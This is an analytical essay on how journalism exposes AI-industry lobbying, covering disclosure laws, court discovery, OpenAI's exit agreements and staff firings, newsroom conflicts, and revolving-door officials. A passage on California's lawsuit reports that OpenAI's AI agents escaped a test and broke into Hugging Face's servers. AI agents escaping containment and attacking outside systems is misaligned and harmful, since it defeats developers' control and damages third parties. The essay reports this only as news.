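Most lobbyists comply with the law. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, checks a random sample of reports every year, and the GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates that lobbyists had records to support the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports. But 22 percent of reports listed lobbyists who hadn't fully disclosed their previous federal jobs. The auditors reviewed only 101 quarterly reports, so the true share could be roughly 14 to 30 percent. Enforcement is weak. Congress referred lobbyists to the Justice Department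 for 12,391 failures to file from 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had corrected only about 46 percent of them by December 2025.

Much influence is also exempt from the law, including advertising aimed at voters. People who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client generally don't have to register, so a chief executive who calls three senators in a month could change a bill without appearing in any report as a lobbyist.

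### State files and court exhibits

State records are sometimes better. Illinois publishes "witness slips", in which people and companies register support for or opposition to a bill before a hearing, so a reporter can learn a company's position while there is still time to affect the vote. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter which bills they worked on, but not which side they took. State public records laws also tend to cover governors and agencies more fully than legislators. In New York, where the governor's office rewrote the RAISE Act over several months, letters from companies to her staff would have been the most useful documents to request.

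Court cases can reveal more than any of these, because a company can't simply refuse a judge's order to produce its files. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business went to trial in spring 2026. According to Transformer, the evidence included Greg Brockman's diary, which described his turmoil over the change, and a filing that showed Sam Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had worked with OpenAI. Around the same time, a House committee opened an inquiry into Altman's possible conflicts of interest, and seven Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to review his investments.

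None of this was about frontier safety rules, because discovery covers only what is relevant to a lawsuit, and Musk's was about OpenAI's structure. The diary is quotable, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI asked legislators to do. Each side also picks the exhibits that help it win, so a reporter who quotes one line of a diary should read the surrounding pages.

California's lawsuit is more promising. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Its lawyers will presumably look for warnings from OpenAI's staff to prove this. Such warnings would be the closest thing yet to the tobacco papers, but OpenAI may have none in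 its files, or may have acted on the ones it received.

The public may not see the documents even if they exist. Judges often let companies keep discovery material confidential until a trial, and most cases settle before one. Newspapers can ask the judge to unseal documents filed with the court. The attorney general could also copy Minnesota and refuse to settle unless OpenAI publishes its files. But Minnesota's case took four years, and if California's takes as long, it will end in 2030, after Illinois's first audits and probably several more rounds of federal legislation.

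### OpenAI's exit agreements

A confidentiality agreement can delay a story even when the source wants to tell it. In 1995 CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, because its lawyers feared the company would sue the network for persuading him to break his agreement. The interview aired the following February. By then the company had been collecting private records about Wigand to try to discredit him.

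In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worried about the company's approach to safety, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

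Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

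This is unusually clear evidence that a story changed an AI company's conduct. Altman was responding directly to the story, and no pending bill or rival's campaign explains the timing. The reversal was easy because OpenAI could change its contracts without anyone's permission and lost little by doing so. Its current staff also had good reason to read the story and complain, since they would have to sign the same papers one day.

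The episode didn't involve lobbying or change any law, but it made it safer for former employees to talk to reporters and legislators. It may therefore have contributed to later stories that people wouldn't credit to Vox.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers in California from punishing some employees for reporting a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. SB 1047, a stricter bill that was vetoed, had also included whistleblower protections.

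These protections do little for a reporter investigating lobbying. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a government affairs employee is unlikely to qualify. They protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. SB 53 would protect a safety engineer who sends the attorney general proof of a concealed test failure, but not a Northmoor lobbyist who gives a journalist the self-auditing amendment.

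### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, and the researchers posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied publicly that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

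The researchers' account is very different. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term corporate interests.

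Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI had recently suffered a serious security failure and had good reason to control information about its defences, but a company can also apply a reasonable policy more strictly to people it finds troublesome. The messages that led to the firings would help settle the question, but OpenAI may be unable to release them without revealing the information it says it was protecting.

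The effect on other sources depends more on what employees now expect than on who is right. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. If staff think they can be fired even for approved contact with an outside evaluator, few will risk unapproved contact with a reporter. But the three researchers can now speak more freely, and the publicity may make OpenAI more cautious about firing another critic.

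The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their reports may become a better source for journalists than leaks, because the evaluators have access to systems that few employees could describe without breaking a rule. But the evaluators' job is to study safety, so they probably won't report on the company's lobbying.

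### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, revolving doors and exaggerated claims about technology. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that experts had assembled while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around the EU's AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The researchers narrowed 24,629 search results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, then took the sample of 75 from those. Two people read each article separately and then settled their disagreements.

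The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but a different pair of readers might have agreed on a total other than 249, so that number is less reliable than it looks.

Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, or about two out of 75. The experts had been collecting articles about influence, so they naturally found more mentions of lobbying. But the Reuters figure suggests that someone who followed AI regulation through ordinary wire reports would seldom have read about the lobbying behind it. Reuters mentioned public arguments, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, far more often.

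The study also defines its subject broadly. A chief executive who says in public that a rule is too expensive may be wrong or self-interested, but legislators can hear the argument and reject it. Counting this alongside a secret payment makes the industry's influence look larger and more uniform than it is. The researchers used a broad definition because they wanted a complete list of possible tactics, which is reasonable if readers don't treat the list as a measure of how well those tactics work.

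Birhane and her colleagues say their results don't show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. The results also don't show that the reporting stopped anything, because the study doesn't follow what happened after an article appeared. In a public summary of the research, they list independent investigative journalism among the ways to resist capture, which may be good advice, but the study doesn't test whether it works.

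### Fewer reporters and conflicting interests

Finding documents and persuading employees to talk takes months, and many newsrooms now have fewer people to do it. The Washington Post, which exposed the origins of the opioid enforcement law, cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Its owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. The paper's financial losses are enough to explain the cuts, but the cuts could limit future investigations as much as if they had been made to protect Amazon. Heese and colleagues found that companies seem to break more rules after local newspapers close.

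Reporters who remain depend heavily on the companies for information. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times articles on AI in which 67 percent of quotations came from commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. Journalists have to quote the companies often because the companies build the models. But a reporter who relies on early access to new products may hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

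Publishers have also become business partners or legal opponents of the companies they cover. Many license their articles to OpenAI for use in its products, while the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune have sued it for using their articles without permission. The earlier theories predict that newsrooms paid by an AI company will investigate it less, but several have published damaging stories anyway.

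| Newsroom | Publisher's position | Story about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vox | Licensing deal announced in May 2024 | Exit agreements, the same month |
| Wall Street Journal | Licensing deal announced in May 2024 | Dismissal of three safety researchers |
| WIRED | Licensing deal announced in August 2024 | Testimony for the Illinois liability shield |
| New York Times | Sued OpenAI in December 2023 | Brockman's missing $25 million donation |

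Vox Media announced its deal 12 days after the first story about the exit agreements, so the company was probably negotiating while the reporter was working on the story. This is good evidence that the business side didn't control the newsroom. But the table can't include stories that an editor rejected or that a reporter never proposed.

Petrova's model suggests that the size of a deal matters. The Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, including credit for using OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue at the time. A publisher of that size would have little reason to damage its reputation for the money. The pressure could be much greater at a small outlet. Axios agreed in 2025 to let OpenAI fund its expansion into four cities,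 where a few reporters' salaries may depend on the partnership continuing.

A newspaper that sues an AI company has the opposite incentive. The New York Times would gain if a jury thought badly of OpenAI, and readers might reasonably wonder whether that affects its choice of stories. Newspapers usually deal with both problems by separating reporters from the business staff and disclosing the deal or lawsuit in relevant articles. Readers can then allow for possible bias in what they read, but they still can't see what the newspaper left out.

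### Donors with views on AI risk

Nonprofits have funded work that replaces some of the lost reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for journalists to work at established newsrooms, gives grants for individual stories and publishes Transformer. One of its funders is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

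Critics in the industry argue that donors who fear AI are engaged in outside lobbying, because they are paying for stories that will make everyone else fear it too. If a tobacco company had funded a newsletter on smoking and placed reporters at national newspapers, few people would have trusted the results. The AI donors may have better motives, but the stories they fund could still be inaccurate.

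Transformer has a point of view. Its article on OpenAI's change of position in Illinois praised the company for backing regulation "with actual teeth" and called the change a positive development for everyone. Someone who thinks frontier AI laws are premature would have described the same facts differently. The article also relied on written testimony that someone shared with the newsletter, and people tend to give documents to outlets they expect to be sympathetic.

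However, the testimony was real, and it made OpenAI look better than the earlier coverage had. Transformer has also criticised Anthropic, the company whose policies are closest to the views of Transformer's donors, for circulating a weak federal bill. A newsletter that existed to promote Anthropic would probably have ignored or defended the bill.

The main safeguards are similar to those at other nonprofit newsrooms. Tarbell names its funders and says they have no influence over coverage, and the journalists it places elsewhere work under their host newsroom's editors. The Project On Government Oversight goes a little further for its news division, publishing a donation policy and having an outside panel advise on its journalism. Shapiro's suggestion that journalists disclose their politics applies to funders too, because readers can judge a story more easily if they know its funders want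 stricter rules.

These safeguards work best for stories based on documents, because anyone can compare a quotation with the testimony it came from, whoever paid the reporter. It is much harder to check which investigations an outlet chose not to pursue. Donors who worry about catastrophe will presumably fund more reporting on Leading the Future than on Public First, and neither an editorial firewall nor a disclosure at the end of an article would correct that. The remedy is for newsrooms with different sources of income to investigate both networks, which becomes harder as those supported mainly by readers and advertisers shrink.

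## Officials who move between government and AI companies

Reporters can find stories in job announcements even without leaked documents. When an official joins an AI company, or an investor joins the government, there is a name, a date and often a sum of money to report. A clause on who may audit a frontier model is harder to report on because it lacks these details, and people outside the negotiations may not know who wrote it.

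The revolving door can affect policy in several ways, some much easier to report than others. A former Senate aide who lobbies for Northmoor, the fictional developer, can get her old boss to take a call. She also understands how a bill gets through committee, which is useful to Northmoor even after her old boss retires. An official who hopes to work at Northmoor may go easy on it, but a reporter would struggle to prove that, because the two sides may never have discussed a job. People who move from AI companies into government can bring investments with them.

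### What a connection is worth

Lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for expertise, while critics say they pay for connections. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at lobbyists who used to work for a senator and what clients pay them after that senator leaves office. These former aides know as much as before, but one of their connections has lost most of its value, so a sudden fall in their pay should reflect the lost connection.

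The economists used federal disclosure reports to track lobbyists' revenue, and matched former congressional staff to the politicians they had worked for. Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24 percent less after that senator left office, and the drop was larger when the senator was more senior. *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010), an earlier column by the same economists, reports that the drop lasted at least three years. It also addresses the objection that weak politicians may hire weak aides whose careers were already declining. In that case, revenue should have declined gradually beforehand, but it fell abruptly when the senator left.

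The column puts the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice. The Cato Institute's *Economists can actually measure the value of insider connections* points out that several lobbyists often share a contract, so the figure doesn't measure lost personal pay.

LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections*, a summary from the university where one of the economists works, overstates the findings by presenting them as definitive evidence against the claim that expertise matters more than connections. About three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, and at least some of that presumably paid for expertise.

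The study also doesn't show that clients got the laws they wanted. In *The revolving door*, Draca (2012) says that he and his colleagues have "no direct evidence" of a payback, though he thinks clients must expect one. The clients could be mistaken, or they could be paying for early warning of a bill they can't stop.

Reporters who rely on the lobbying register will miss some former officials. d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, found that lobbying firms' revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when they hired former officials who did not register as lobbyists.

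### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. At the end of November 2025, the New York Times reported that he still had at least 449 stakes in AI-linked companies that his policies could help, although he had claimed he had sold most of his AI assets. Public Citizen repeated these findings in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* and called on him to resign.

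Sacks replied that the newspaper had spent months on accusations that lacked evidence, and his lawyers said it had ignored ethics guidance, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025). The number 449 needs some caution because it counts a small stake in a company that uses AI the same as a large stake in one that builds it. Sacks may also sincerely favour light regulation and profit from it. Outsiders can't easily tell belief from self-interest, which is a good reason to make officials sell such stakes before they take the job.

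The controversy was still in the news on December 12, when Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) appeared. The day before, Trump had signed his executive order on preemption, which clearly fell within Sacks's responsibilities. Nobody has produced evidence that the Times story slowed or softened that order.

Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026, four months after the story. He was a "special government employee", a temporary status that limits service to 130 days in a 12-month period. He told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. In September 2025, before the Times story, Senator Warren's office (2025) released a letter pointing out that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day. His investment firm said he was splitting his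 weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it.

Outsiders couldn't check this explanation when Warren wrote, because the White House hadn't published a count of Sacks's days. Sacks may instead have left because he spoke out on the Iran war. Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026) notes that he did so weeks before leaving. The Times story may have made the White House less willing to stretch the limit further, but the evidence shows only that he left after the story.

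David Sacks remained a presidential adviser after leaving his post as AI and crypto czar. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks said the new role let him make recommendations on a wider range of technologies. In May he was still among the advisers arguing about Trump's order on frontier models.

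### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. By that July he had founded his own company and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). He then became a non-executive co-founder of the AI developer Mistral. His biography at the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, also lists him as a member of the national committee of experts on AI. He therefore had a stake in one developer's success while sitting on a public body that advised on the whole industry.

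After France opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position to try to weaken the AI Act, PYMNTS reported. She also cited press coverage of O's "spectacular enrichment".

O had publicly opposed the draft Act, helping to organise an open letter in June 2023 in which European executives objected to it. France also had its own reasons to protect a promising national company, and Germany and Italy reached the same position though he had never been a minister in either country. He may well have influenced the French government, but it is hard to say how different its position would have been without him.

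The senator's accusation came after the main negotiations had ended, too late to affect them. In June 2024 France's ethics authority for public officials confirmed that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding of wrongdoing. He had already left the ministry, so the coverage couldn't force him out. He later testified under oath to an Assemblée nationale inquiry that he had started another AI company after co-founding Mistral.

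### Matt Clifford's holdings

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, wrote the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which made 50 recommendations on how the country should invest in and use AI. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer accepted all of them and made Clifford his AI adviser. About a week later, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* revealed that he had been on the advisory board of an AI investment fund at Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm. Clifford replied that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and given no advice on any AI company.

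The UK government has published a long list of Clifford's shareholdings. According to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025), a minister told Parliament on January 21 that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed to safeguards. Clifford had already mentioned those safeguards in his reply to the journalists, so their story probably didn't lead to the safeguards.

He announced in June that he would step down as adviser. Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* reports that he wanted more time with a sick family member, and nothing connects the decision to the coverage. He also stayed on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aria), a publicly funded body, and he would have had little reason to do so if he wanted to escape scrutiny.

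In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic to lead its international affairs while still chairing Aria. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee, raised a conflict of interest, and Clifford resigned from Aria on September 7, after five days at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that he said he didn't want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that a government department had already reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, and credits Parliament with undoing the arrangement.

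This is the clearest case of scrutiny leading to a departure, although an MP did more than a newspaper to cause it. Clifford's departure from Aria removed the conflict there, but he still works for Anthropic, which therefore employs someone who wrote the government's AI plan and knows the people carrying it out. If political connections work in Britain as they do in America, his will be most valuable while those people are in office. LSE notes that economists couldn't repeat the American study in the UK because the UK has no equivalent disclosure law.

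### Fellows paid by donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the story. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main allies on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

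The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said the foundation had let him run the project independently, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that fellows from large AI companies didn't necessarily support them, and that some former employees were quite critical of those companies.

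A fellowship can influence policy without instructing its fellows, by choosing people who already agree with its donors. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* provides some support for that claim, since it mentions fellows who have written against overly burdensome AI regulation.

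Critics of the fellowship have made nearly opposite complaints. In 2023 they thought the donors were protecting the industry, and feared that fellows focused on long-term dangers would distract Congress from immediate rules restricting technology companies. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 critics were accusing the foundation's network of a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism". These later critics thought the donors were frightening people into regulating the industry. Both groups could cite the same payments, because a record of who funded a salary doesn't show what the employee did in the job.

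In December 2023 Politico also reported on a congressional AI fellowship programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of its funding, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Because Politico examined both programmes, it is harder to dismiss as a tool of either side.

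The scrutiny doesn't seem to have hurt Horizon much. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. In 2026 Rutgers University advertised the fellowship to students and graduates who could start by August 2027.

### Disclosures, departures and rules

| Case | Disclosure or recusal | Departure | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
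| Sacks | None shown | Left his post at a legal limit, four months after the story | None shown |
| O | Ethics authority opened a file | Had already left the ministry | None shown |
| Clifford | Government published his holdings and safeguards | Left Aria after an MP's challenge | None shown |
| Congressional fellows | Horizon explained its funding | None shown | None shown |

Disclosure, recusal and departure are separate results, though people often treat each as implying the next. Disclosure lets readers take an official's conflict of interest into account but leaves the official in charge of the decision. Recusal removes the official from particular decisions, and departure removes the official from all of them. None of the three changes a rule that the official has already helped to write.

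Officials can step back from conflicting roles without a scandal. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, agreed to suspend his seats on several boards, including Google Cloud's, until his term ends in March 2027 (Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026)). This reduces the conflict during his term but does less about the incentive to please a future employer, since he could return to the industry afterwards. The Commission says it has added safeguards for that period too.

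None of the four stories tied its subject to a particular clause in a frontier AI law, which may be why none of them led to a change in such a law. Sacks advised on all federal AI policy, and Clifford's plan was mostly about investment and public services. Legislators angry about either man's finances would still have had to decide which rule to change and in which direction.

### A small pool of experts

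Journalists will probably continue to find revolving-door stories in AI easily, because few people understand frontier models well, most of those people work for the companies that build them, and governments need their help. Zwetsloot argues that government can't oversee the technology without more independent expertise. Most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, far less than they could have made in the private sector. A ban on hiring from AI companies would prevent some conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people best able to notice when a safety report is misleading.

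Restrictions on later jobs can also discourage people from entering government. Research published by the Cato Institute compared US states that adopted revolving-door laws for legislators at different times. The laws reduced the number of new candidates in each district by 0.12, from an average of 0.91, and made incumbents about 3 percentage points more likely to run again. A long ban on returning to industry might discourage engineers even more than legislators, because engineers have better-paid alternatives. A narrower rule could let a former official work at Northmoor as an engineer while barring contact with her old office for a year or two.

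A job move is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing on its own. A story about one person can also distract readers from the rule, as Tom Marino's withdrawal may have done after the opioid investigation, and famous cases can make a common practice look exceptional. *Portes tournantes*, a French watchdog's report, names O among the former ministers who made headlines but argues that the problem extends well beyond them.

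A reporter can make a story about one official more useful by finding out what the official worked on, as the Washington Post did with the former agency lawyer behind the opioid law. With AI, offices may decline to say. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, his office didn't respond.
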